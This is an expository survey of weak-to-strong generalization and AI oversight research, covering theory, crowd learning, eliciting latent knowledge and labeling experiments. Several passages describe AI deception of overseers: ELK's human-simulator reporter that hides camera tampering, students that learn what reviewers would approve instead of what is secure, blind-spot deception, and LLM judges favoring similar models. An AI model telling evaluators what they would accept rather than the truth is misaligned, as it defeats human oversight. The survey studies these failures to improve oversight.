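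*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the original theorem, which does not cover classification, to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models. The misfit becomes the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart the student's and teacher's predicted probabilities are. The extended theorem guarantees that the student has a lower cross-entropy than the teacher, which usually but not always means fewer wrong answers.

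### Correct labels on similar examples

A student can also correct a mistake because the teacher labeled similar examples correctly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a crude teacher for movie reviews. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. It labels "an incredible waste of time" positive, but it correctly labels many reviews that say much the same thing in other words. If a student gives similar reviews the same answer, copying the mistake would mean contradicting those correct labels, so it fits the teacher's labels better overall by labeling this review negative.

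The same thing could happen with the resident whose cut-off is 0.55 instead of 0.50, and who therefore mislabels 10% of the images that show the disease. Suppose pretraining has given the student a representation in which all the diseased images lie close together, far from the healthy ones. A boundary at 0.55 would cut through this group, nine tenths of which the resident labels +. A student that treats similar images alike will label the whole group +.

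Lang and colleagues turn this into a limit on the student's error. Take all the examples that have the same correct label and that the teacher has labeled, and let α be the share it got wrong. Two examples are neighbors if, for instance, one is a paraphrase of the other. The *expansion* c measures how well neighbors connect the correctly labeled examples to the mislabeled ones: any large enough group that contains a share p of the correctly labeled examples must have neighbors among more than a share cp of the mislabeled ones. (The theorem needs this only for groups that some possible student would get right.) If the student always gives neighbors the same answer, then

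student's error ≤ its disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c).

A student that is sometimes inconsistent between neighbors adds a further term.

To test this, Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a pretrained text representation. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time, the student disagreed with the teacher on 12%, and the estimated expansion was 0.85. If the student's disagreements had nothing to do with the teacher's mistakes, its error could be as high as 11 + 12 = 23%. The formula lowers the limit to 12 + 11 × (1 − 1.27) = 9%, and a tighter version gives 5%. The student was wrong on 4%. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the expansion was 0.50. The limit was 37%, and the student was wrong on 35%, slightly more often than its teacher.

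The student could also judge reviews that the teacher had abstained on. It misjudged 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, even though it had trained only on reviews containing "incredible" or "horrible".

Whether a student can outperform its weak teacher depends on the student's representation. A student that only counts words can give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word no weight. It then reproduces the teacher's labels perfectly and learns nothing about reviews that contain neither word. Even a good representation does not help if the teacher mislabels a whole group of similar examples, because none of them has a correctly labeled neighbor. Zhang and Chaudhuri's example of a resident who misdiagnoses one type of case is such a situation. A developer also needs correct labels to measure the expansion, because expansion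 depends on which weak labels are wrong.

### Stopping before the student copies everything

Large neural networks can represent most of their teacher's mistakes, but may take a long time to learn them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this slowness is enough for a student to beat its teacher, even in very simple networks. The networks have two layers, and the first is random and fixed, so training changes only the second. The student's only advantage is that it has more neurons. The teacher trains on unlimited correct labels, so all its errors come from having too few neurons. The student then starts with its second-layer weights at zero, trains on the teacher's answers, and stops early, before it learns many of the teacher's errors.

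Early stopping works because gradient descent learns some patterns faster than others. If the student is extremely wide, then by time t it has learned a share

1 − e^(−ψt)

of each pattern in the teacher's answers, where ψ is large for simple patterns and small for complicated ones. Suppose the correct function is a single pattern of size 1 with ψ = 1. The teacher overstates it by 0.3 and adds 0.4 of a pattern with ψ = 0.01 that should not be there, so its error is again 0.25. At t = 8, the student has learned 99.97% of the first pattern and 8% of the second, and its error is about 0.09. At t = 800, it has learned nearly all of both, and its error is 0.25, like the teacher's.

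Medvedev and colleagues also found that if the correct function has size 1, the student's error cannot fall much below the square of the teacher's. At best, a teacher with an error of 0.5 can produce a student with an error of about 0.25, and a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce one with an error of about 0.01. Better teachers allow proportionally larger gains. This limit applies to students that start from zero, so a pretrained student might do better.

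Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed that a student can reach this limit, up to a constant factor, when the correct function consists of patterns of a single degree of complexity. Their proof assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which fits their simulations. Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions and the correct function is quadratic. Ignoring constants, a teacher with a million neurons has an error of about 1/100, and its student can reach 1/10,000. A teacher with fewer than 10,000 neurons learns almost nothing about the function, and the student cannot recover what the teacher's answers leave out.

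The best time to stop training depends on the correct function. If it combines simple and complicated patterns, a student that stops early misses the complicated ones, while one that trains long enough to learn them also learns more of the teacher's errors. Oliveira and Paquette give examples in which, for this reason, no stopping time reaches the quadratic limit.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes small convolutional networks, in which the student also learns its own features. In its model of the data, some inputs contain an easy clue to the correct label, some a hard one, and some both. The linear teacher relies on the easy clue. When an input contains both, the teacher's label is likely to be right, so the student can learn the hard clue from it. The student can then label inputs that contain only the hard clue, on which the teacher is unreliable. With plenty of data, early stopping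 improves this student too.

### What the teacher leaves out

Weak labels can also mislead the student by what they leave out. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare a student trained on weak labels with the same student trained on correct ones. They find that the gap between the two depends on patterns that the student can represent and the teacher can't. Suppose severity also depends on tissue texture, which the resident can't see. The resident's ratings don't vary with texture, so a student that can measure texture still learns to give it no weight.

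Researchers can calculate the overlap between what the teacher misses and what the student could learn from the two models' activations, without correct labels. Xue and colleagues tested this measure on 150 small transformers and 52 LLMs, and it correlated strongly with how well the students did. It predicts trends rather than a particular student's error.

A more capable student can represent more patterns that its teacher misses, so it can lose more by training on weak labels. This might partly explain why larger students recovered less of the performance gap on chess puzzles, although the opposite happened on the language tasks. An active learner could discover that texture matters by asking a physician about images that differ only in texture, but a student with a fixed set of weak labels has no way to discover this.

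### The objection that the student will copy its teacher

These explanations all depend on something preventing the student from fitting the weak labels perfectly. If a student can represent the teacher's answers exactly and trains until it matches them on every input, the misfit is zero and the student does no better than the teacher. Large networks can fit almost any set of labels, so a powerful student might learn its teacher's mistakes too.

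Students do copy some of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues found that students began to overfit to these errors before finishing one pass through the training data. The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%. They can agree on the correct answer for at most 70% of questions, so the student must have copied the teacher's wrong answer on at least 15%, which is half of the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best point improved the results considerably, but the researchers needed correct labels to find that point.

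In the same experiments, however, larger students agreed with their teachers less than smaller ones did, even without early stopping. Greater capacity should have made copying easier, but another model's mistakes can be harder to predict than the correct answers, which may explain the lower agreement. A student capable enough to predict both could still copy the mistakes.

A student can also copy a mistake in training without repeating it later, which is called *benign overfitting*. A large network can memorize a wrong label by using details that occur in only one training image, such as a speck of dust, and these details have no effect on its answers to new images. Wu and Sahai proved that this can happen in a simplified model of classification, even when the teacher's labels are barely better than random guesses. Depending on conditions such as the number of weak labels, the student either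 generalizes or ends up guessing at random. Xue and colleagues show that the mistakes that are harmless in this way are those that do not align with the main features of the student's representation. If the score is one of those features, the mistakes of a resident who uses the wrong cut-off would not be harmless in this way, because every new image has a score.

In some theoretical settings, by contrast, the student never reaches the right answer, even with unlimited data. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, assume that a pretrained model has several ways of answering a question and that alignment should change how often it uses each one. They prove that training on weak labels leaves a permanent error in this setting, because both the pretrained model and the weak labels are biased and mixing them does not generally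 remove the bias. In their experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers to grade-school math problems.

The same paper examines *label refinement*, in which the strong model sees some weak answers as examples and then writes new answers to train on. This helps only to the extent that the model can tell which way of answering the examples call for. If it picks the right way 80% of the time, 20% of the new answers come from a wrong one, no matter how many it writes. Somerstep and colleagues describe another procedure that converges to the right answer, but they consider it too idealized for tasks like mathematical reasoning. They use it to show that the remaining error comes from the current methods, not from the problem itself.

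The objection is most serious when the teacher is a person. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from human text and will probably become very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. Their student models had no comparable training in imitating small language models, so the results may look better than they would with human teachers. A model trained on millions of code reviews, for example, may predict quite well which security holes reviewers tend to miss. It then has two concepts that fit the reviewers' labels, secure code and code that a reviewer would approve. The second fits better because it also matches the wrong labels.

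## What weak labels alone cannot reveal

Reviewers' labels alone cannot tell a developer how code that a reviewer would approve differs from code that is secure. A weak label g is the correct answer f plus the labeler's error e, and adding any amount h to the correct answer while subtracting it from the error leaves the label unchanged:

g = f + e = (f + h) + (e − h).

If a resident rates the severity of a case as 7, the right rating may be 6, with the resident 1 too high, or 8, with the resident 1 too low. Asking more residents does not show which is right, because if the right rating were higher and every resident's error were lower by the same amount, their ratings would not change. Li and Cai point out that comparing teachers shows how their errors differ but not what their errors have in common.

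### Two worlds with the same labels

Li and Cai give an example in which this missing information reverses a practical decision. Each case has three traits, u, z and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Teacher 1 rates a case 2u + z + v, and teacher 2 rates it −2u + z − v. The student can detect u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from teacher 1 and −2u + z from teacher 2. The correct rating is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B.

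In world A, teacher 1 is off by 1.5u + z, which gives a mean squared error of 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. Its student is off by 1.5u + z − v, for an error of 4.25. In world B, teacher 1 is off by 2.5u + z + 2v, for an error of 11.25, and its student is off by 2.5u + z + v, for an error of 8.25.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of teacher 1's student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
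| Teacher 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of teacher 2's student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights on teachers 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Training a student on teacher 1 therefore raises the error by 1 in world A and lowers it by 3 in world B. The cases, the ratings and the trained students are identical in both worlds, so a developer without expert labels who is choosing between teacher 1 and a student trained on it can do no better than flip a coin, however many unlabeled cases are available.

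The developer could also train the student on a weighted average of the two teachers' ratings. The best weights for world A give an error of 2 there but 3 in world B. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no other choice guarantees a lower error.

The misfit between teacher 1 and its student is 1 in both worlds, even though the student loses accuracy in one and gains it in the other. The misfit theorem does not apply because it requires a student that can represent the correct answers, and this student cannot, since those answers depend on v. If the developer knew that the student could represent them, they could calculate the gain from training from the misfit, without any expert labels. Even then, they might not know the best weights.

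### Choosing between teachers

A teacher's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much weight its ratings should get. Suppose resident A's ratings have an error of 0.1 in a pattern the student can represent and 0.7 in a pattern it cannot. Resident B's only error is 0.3, in another pattern the student can represent. If the patterns are uncorrelated, the squared error is 0.50 for A and 0.09 for B. But a student that can represent the correct answers does not learn A's 0.7 error, so its own squared error is 0.01 after learning from A and 0.09 after learning from B.

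Weighting A at 15% and B at 85% makes the combined ratings most accurate, but a student trained on them has an error of 0.065. Weights of 90% for A and 10% for B are best for the student and reduce its error to 0.009. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these two errors can be arbitrarily large. In their simulations, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all patterns and 0.34 when they were not. They leave open how often real teachers differ in this way.

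Finding the best weights takes surprisingly little extra information. Let s₁ and s₂ be the answers of the students trained on teachers 1 and 2. The difference between the two students' errors is

mean of s₁² − mean of s₂² − 2 × mean of f(s₁ − s₂).

The developer can calculate the first two terms from unlabeled data. Only the last term involves the correct answer f, and it is a single number. With m teachers, at most m − 1 such numbers are missing, because each student needs to be compared with only one other.

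In the two-worlds example, the missing number is +2 in world A and −2 in world B. A developer can estimate it by multiplying each expert rating by the difference between the two students' answers and averaging the results. With 21 expert labels, the average has the wrong sign about 1% of the time.

For m teachers and n expert labels, the expected excess error from choosing imperfect weights is at most about (m − 1)/n times the mean squared size of the expert's ratings. With five teachers, ratings of mean squared size 1 and 100 expert labels, that is 0.04. This bound does not depend on the number of features in the student's representation, whereas a student trained only on expert labels needs more labels when the correct answer depends on more features. Weak teachers are therefore most useful when expert labels are few and some mixture of the teachers comes close to the truth. If even the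 best mixture produces a student with an avoidable error of 0.2, using more expert labels to choose the weights will not remove that error.

Knowing exactly how the teachers were made further reduces the number of expert labels needed. For example, if each teacher is a least-squares fit to the correct answers on known features, its ratings reveal the part of the correct answer that those features capture. Expert labels are then needed only for the part of the students' differences that involves patterns no teacher picks up. Li and Cai call the size of this part the unresolved trace, and in their simulations the excess error roughly doubled each time the trace doubled. However, nobody has such an exact description of a human reviewer or an LLM judge, so the full m − 1 applies to them.

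These results assume squared error and a *linear learner*, meaning that training on a mixture of two teachers' labels produces the same mixture of the students trained on each teacher alone. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer on a fixed representation, or if gradient descent on such a layer starts from zero and stops at a preset time. The assumption breaks when the developer picks a new stopping time for each set of labels or, as Burns and colleagues did, fine-tunes the whole network. The calculation of how many expert labels are enough therefore does not carry over directly to language models. The impossibility result still applies to them, because the two worlds give any learner identical data.

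### A few expert labels and an unreliable crowd

The same division of labor works when most of the data are worthless. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) suppose that only a share α of the data is genuine and that an adversary may have chosen the rest. If α is 1/2, the fake data can be a copy of the genuine data shifted by a large amount, so nobody can tell which half is real. But the learner can still return two answers, one of which is right, an approach called *list-decodable learning*.

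Suppose 1,000 workers each report a measurement, but only 200 are honest, and the reports form five similar clusters of 200. Any of the five could be the honest one, so the learner returns the center of each. An adversary who controls the false reports cannot make this list much longer, because only five clusters of that size fit into 1,000 reports. False reports close to the honest cluster shift its center only slightly, and those far away fall into a separate cluster.

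A learner can then use a few verified data points to pick out the right answer, a setting that Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant call the *semi-verified model*. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log(m) verified points, for much the same reason that binary search needs only ten questions for 1,000 points. Most of the information comes from the crowd, and the expert is needed only to identify which part of the crowd to believe.

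The chosen answer can still be imprecise. When estimating an average, the guaranteed error bound is on the order of σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data, or about 2.2σ when α = 0.2. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) observes that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, and that using verified points to choose from such a list did not remove its error. The best achievable accuracy with a given number of verified points was still an open question.

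A learner that can put the same question to many people can do better, since it can find out who is unreliable. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, assume that a share α of the labelers is always right and that the others may answer in any way, even in collusion. Suppose 40 of 100 residents are perfect:

- If more than 60 give the same answer, at least one perfect resident is among them, so the answer is right.
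- If no answer has more than 60 votes, the learner asks the physician and dismisses everyone who was wrong. This removes at least 40 people and none of the perfect ones, who now make up at least two thirds of those left.

One expert label is therefore enough to make the majority trustworthy. The unreliable residents can avoid dismissal only by answering correctly, and then they do no harm. With fewer perfect labelers, the learner repeats the process. Awasthi and colleagues prove that it needs at most 2/α expert labels, or ten if α is 0.2, regardless of the size of the data set.

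Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, no longer require perfect labelers. Even if 80% of the crowd is adversarial, a constant number of expert labels is enough, as long as the others make only random mistakes, at a rate below α/16 on every input. For α = 0.2, that is 1.25%, so the reliable fifth of the crowd still has to be very reliable. As an example of a majority that is confidently wrong, they cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (It is Harrisburg.)

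Both methods depend on some labelers being right where the others are wrong. If every resident has learned the cut-off of 0.55, α is zero. The residents all agree, so the learner never consults the physician, and no candidate on its list is correct. So how well a few expert labels can correct a crowd of AI judges depends on how many mistakes the judges share.

### Mistakes that models share

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar different language models' mistakes are. Their score compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is

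(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. A developer who uses the second model to check the first will catch 45% of its mistakes instead of 90%. Without correct labels, the developer cannot notice this, because two independent models that are each right about 95% of the time would also agree on 91% of questions.

The full score also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Goel and colleagues calculated it for 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study does not show whether the trend has continued, and the cause is unclear.

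In weak-to-strong training across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students also gained more on tasks where they and their teachers had made different mistakes beforehand. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. One reason for the link is that a teacher with different weaknesses can supply knowledge that the student lacks. Students trained on the weak teacher's labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels.

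When models act as judges, shared mistakes inflate the grades. In a study of nine judges, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scored against an answer key, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

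Students can also be confidently wrong where their teachers are unsure. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) call this *blind-spot deception* in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, though they do not measure intent. Both models judge which of two chatbot responses people prefer. The paper measures blind-spot deception as the share of the student's errors in which the student scores the preferred response below 0.25 while the teacher scores it between 0.25 and 0.75.

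Osooli and colleagues tested four combinations of training methods on two data sets about harmless behavior. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. The highest figure came from a pipeline that used reinforcement learning for both teacher and student. On the other data set, the same pipeline reached only 7.3%, and the highest share, 16.2%, came from a pipeline in which the teacher had been fine-tuned on examples instead. The share was higher when the student's confidence scores varied more (a rank correlation of 0.93). It was less strongly correlated with how closely the student's scores moved with the teacher's (0.60), and that correlation could be due to chance. The researchers treat these correlations as exploratory because they come from only eight settings, all using Llama models.

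These errors differ from the security hole the reviewers missed, where the labels are consistently wrong. In a blind spot, the teacher's labels carry little information, so they do little to correct the answers the student already tends to give. Developers still need correct labels to find either kind of error.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The hardest case is a model with information that no labeler has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show under each plan, and people judge whether the forecast footage looks good. Some plans involve tampering with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that footage correctly, the model must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

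The developers therefore train an additional part of the model, called the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. They train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* puts what the model has worked out about the vault into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

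If the labelers make no mistakes on the training data, both reporters fit the labels perfectly. If they make even one mistake, the human simulator fits better, as in the code review example. The two reporters differ on a plan that fools the camera, where the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that nothing is wrong.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept that training might not produce the human simulator. The prediction model already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer a question. They are concerned that nothing in the training data guarantees that the model will answer this way.

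Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant wrote about crowdsourcing and faulty sensors rather than AI oversight, but in their terms the two reporters are a list of two candidates. One verified label could be enough to choose between them, but only if it comes from a situation where they give different answers, which is exactly where the usual labelers are wrong. If someone can open the vault and look, a few such checks may be enough. If nobody can find out what happened, there are no expert labels for the cases that matter, so neither candidate can be ruled out.

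Checks by a better-informed expert also fail to rule out another candidate, a reporter that predicts what this expert would conclude. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a network of causes and effects, some of which the developers cannot observe, and call an agent honest if it reports its own beliefs about all of these causes and effects. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such a strategy may instead produce an agent that gives whatever answers its evaluators would judge to be true.

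The theorem rules out only certainty based on behavior. It does not give the probability that an agent is dishonest, which could be small, and it leaves open methods that examine the model's internal calculations. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal, given an honorable mention, that tries to use the difference between the two reporters. It considers pairs of worlds with identical camera footage, where the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other. The human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening.

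*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on judgments from overseers of varying quality, tells the model the quality of each overseer, and then asks it for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. Unlike ordinary weak labels, these labels show how judgments change as oversight improves. But they do not determine how the trend continues past the best overseer available. If overseers at every level made the same mistake, the labels would not distinguish it from the truth.

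### Answers without labels

Another group of methods avoids human labels on the difficult task. *Unsupervised elicitation* looks for a pattern in the model's answers or activations that has the properties we expect of truth. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so one method looks for a direction in the activations along which such pairs get confident, opposite scores. *Easy-to-hard generalization* trains a model on correct labels for an easy task and applies it to a harder one.

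But other properties behave like truth too. If a statement leans to the political left, its negation probably leans to the right. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether the methods find truth or just the most prominent property. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness. On grade-school math problems, they added a remark that some character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation, which is probably less prominent to the model, usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

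Most methods were also poor at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. The exception was a classifier trained on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and it did well only with the larger of two Llama models. The methods also tended to be about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about math. Combining several methods helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or fine-tuning, which might do better. They warn that a method could fail unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct labels to check it against.

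*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports more encouraging results with peer prediction, a technique from economics that rewards an answer for how well it helps predict other participants' answers. After the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to be deceptive, training it with peer-prediction rewards restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the model that calculated the rewards had only 135 million parameters. In evaluations, the method resisted deception better as the gap in ability between the models widened, whereas an ordinary LLM judge has to be strong and trustworthy itself.

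Peer prediction also uses no correct labels, so it cannot separate f from h in the sum f + h. It works if telling the truth is the best way to predict others' answers, which is plausible when participants know different things and make different mistakes. If they all overlook the same security hole, an answer that also overlooks it predicts the others best.

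## Experiments on dividing a labeling budget in language models

When expert labels are available but cost much more than weak ones, a developer has to decide how many of each to buy and which questions to send to the expert. Mallen and Belrose ran the closest early test of this problem on language models. They priced an expert label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. Only the ratio matters, because the dollar amounts are fictitious and labels for the tasks they have in mind would cost far more.

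The weak labeler was Qwen-1.5 0.5B, fine-tuned on 8,000 correct labels. The strong student was Llama-3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The experiments used seven yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, and most of the tasks came from the experiments of Burns and colleagues. The student trained first on weak labels and then on expert labels for other examples. Each stage ended when results on a validation set stopped improving, and the validation labels counted toward the budget. The 8,000 labels used to train the weak labeler did not count, which makes sense if the small model stands in for reviewers who are already trained.

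### Weak labels, expert labels or both

The best way to spend the money depended on how much there was. Averaged over five of the tasks, the results fell into three ranges:

- *Up to $64*, the student did best with weak labels only. This budget buys 64 expert labels, which are too few to train on, or 640 weak ones.
- *From $256 to $512*, a mixture did best.
- *From about $1,024*, expert labels alone did best.

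Mixing the two kinds of label works because weak labels lose their usefulness sooner than expert labels. The first several hundred weak labels improve the student a lot, since most of them are right. After that, more weak labels mainly repeat the same mistakes, and one expert label helps more than the ten weak labels the same money would buy. With a large enough budget, the student can learn the whole task from expert labels alone. Mixing helped less with a better weak labeler, which had 4 billion parameters, because its labels alone already worked well.

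### Choosing expert questions by uncertainty

In the basic method, the expert labels random examples. Mallen and Belrose also tried *uncertainty sampling*, a standard active learning method. After the weak stage, they bought expert labels for the examples to which the student gave a probability closest to 50%. The table shows the average accuracy on three tasks, with the best mixture of labels for each method and budget. In the last column, the expert again labels random examples, but every prompt includes two weakly labeled examples of the task.

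| Budget | Weak share of labels, basic method | Basic method | Uncertainty sampling | Two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% | 88% |

Uncertainty sampling helped only at the $257 budget, where it gained two points. Each figure averages three runs, which typically differed by one to three points, so the gain could be due to chance. That budget, if fully spent, bought about 1,200 weak labels and 135 expert labels, with roughly half the money going to each. When a weak label cost $0.50 instead of $0.10, uncertainty sampling did slightly worse at this budget than choosing questions at random, at 62% against 63%.

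Three of the other four rows could hardly have shown a gain from uncertainty sampling. At $17 and $65, the best plan buys no expert labels, so there are no questions to choose. At $4,097, it buys no weak labels, so the student has not yet trained on the task when its uncertainty is used to choose questions. The remaining row, $1,025, is the only second test. Uncertainty sampling reached 82% there with about 540 expert labels, compared with about 980 for the basic method, but it spent the difference on weak labels. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues also reached 82% with mostly weak labels and random questions, so the choice of questions may not explain the result.

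Even taken at face value, the gain is small compared with the savings that active learning theory permits. Going by the basic method's results at $257 and $1,025, it would have needed roughly $450 to reach 79%. Uncertainty sampling therefore saved about 40% of the money, whereas binary search can save 99% of the labels. Several differences between the two settings probably contribute:

- *The target is loose.* Savings in the theory grow as the permitted error shrinks. For an error of 20%, which is about where these students were, finding a cut-off takes about five random labels or two to three chosen ones.
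- *The student chooses all its questions at once.* In binary search, each answer determines the next question. Ten questions fixed in advance can only narrow the range to 1/11 of its length, not to 1/1,024.
- *Uncertainty is a poor guide to the weak labeler's mistakes.* A student trained by the resident with the cut-off of 0.55 is least sure about images near 0.55. If it sends the 40 most uncertain of 1,000 images to the physician, they have scores between 0.53 and 0.57, and the physician labels all of them +. The student learns that the cut-off is below 0.53 but not where it is.
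- *The student does not start from nothing.* Pretraining has already taught it most of what it needs, so even random labels go a long way.

The last point would also explain why two examples in the prompt gained five points at $65, more than uncertainty sampling gained at any budget. Whether these examples were correct hardly mattered. Mallen and Belrose think that they make the task more salient to the model, so that training can draw on knowledge already in the model. Uncertainty sampling also has a practical drawback, because the experts have to label examples between two stages of training.

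### Larger models need fewer labels

To test larger students, Mallen and Belrose switched to MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and used weak labels that were 70% accurate. Between 256 and 1,024 expert labels brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying for it.

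Larger models thus seem to shift all three ranges toward smaller budgets, so buying only expert labels becomes the best choice at a smaller budget. Mallen and Belrose call the evidence weak. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to answer questions, and its fine-tuning service may have its own optimizations. MMLU knowledge may also be unusually easy to elicit from such a model. But if the pattern holds, a model that has already learned the answers needs so few expert labels that choosing them well can save very little. The choice could still matter on tasks where the model didn't learn the answers in pretraining or learned wrong ones.

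### Using weak labels only where they help

A developer can also use no expert labels on the task and choose which weak labels to train on. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) first have the student answer questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with an answer key, and train a second output of the model to predict which of its answers are right. On a new task, the student trains on its own answer wherever that answer's predicted probability of being right is above 0.8. Elsewhere it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

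The student was Qwen-14B and the weak teacher Qwen-1.8B. On three tasks, the method raised accuracy by about 2.5 points over ordinary training on weak labels:

| Task | All weak labels | Selective | PGR, all weak labels | PGR, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 88.1% | 90.6% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 80.9% | 83.4% | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) | 81.4% | 83.9% | 0.21 | 0.45 |

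The improvement in PGR looks large because the gap between the teacher and the ceiling was only about 10 points. The selective method beat the best of five other training losses by one point on SciQ, 0.9 on CosmosQA and less than 0.1 on BoolQ. With GPT-2, a much weaker teacher, it beat ordinary training by 2.8 to 5.4 points.

The method depends on the student's ability to judge its own knowledge on an unfamiliar task. Lang, Huang and Li measured this by how often a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong. Guessing would give 50%. After training on ARC, the figure was 89% on SciQ and 79% on BoolQ, but 64% on a harder test of common sense and 48% on grade-school math. Lang, Huang and Li describe the transfer across tasks and difficulties as promising, but the scores were no better than guessing on math, and developers would need them most on hard tasks.

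*Trust Functions* instead filters labels by how likely the teacher is to be right, much like a difference classifier. A small network uses the teacher's internal activations to predict whether each label is correct. It learns to do this from questions with known answers, which may come from a different benchmark. The student then trains on the labels with the highest scores. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, a 14-billion-parameter student averaged 87.1% when trained on the filtered labels, 86.0% on randomly chosen weak labels and 87.0% on correct labels. There was little to gain, because the student scored 79.4% without any training.

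On chess puzzles, which left more room for improvement, the 0.6-billion-parameter teacher found the best move in only 6.9% of cases, but 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. After training on those filtered labels, the same 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of new puzzles. It solved 38.1% after training on random weak labels, 37.5% with the labels in which the teacher was most confident, and 39.9% with correct labels for an equal number of random puzzles.

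Filtered weak labels did better than correct ones here mostly because of which puzzles they covered. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles and replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the student still solved 43.6%. The selected puzzles were easier than average, the opposite of what uncertainty sampling would pick. Ease alone does not explain the result, since random weak labels on equally easy puzzles gave only 35.9%. The advantage was also inconsistent. When all labels were correct, the selected puzzles were better than random ones for two of four students and slightly worse for the other two. In another family of models, the largest student solved 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

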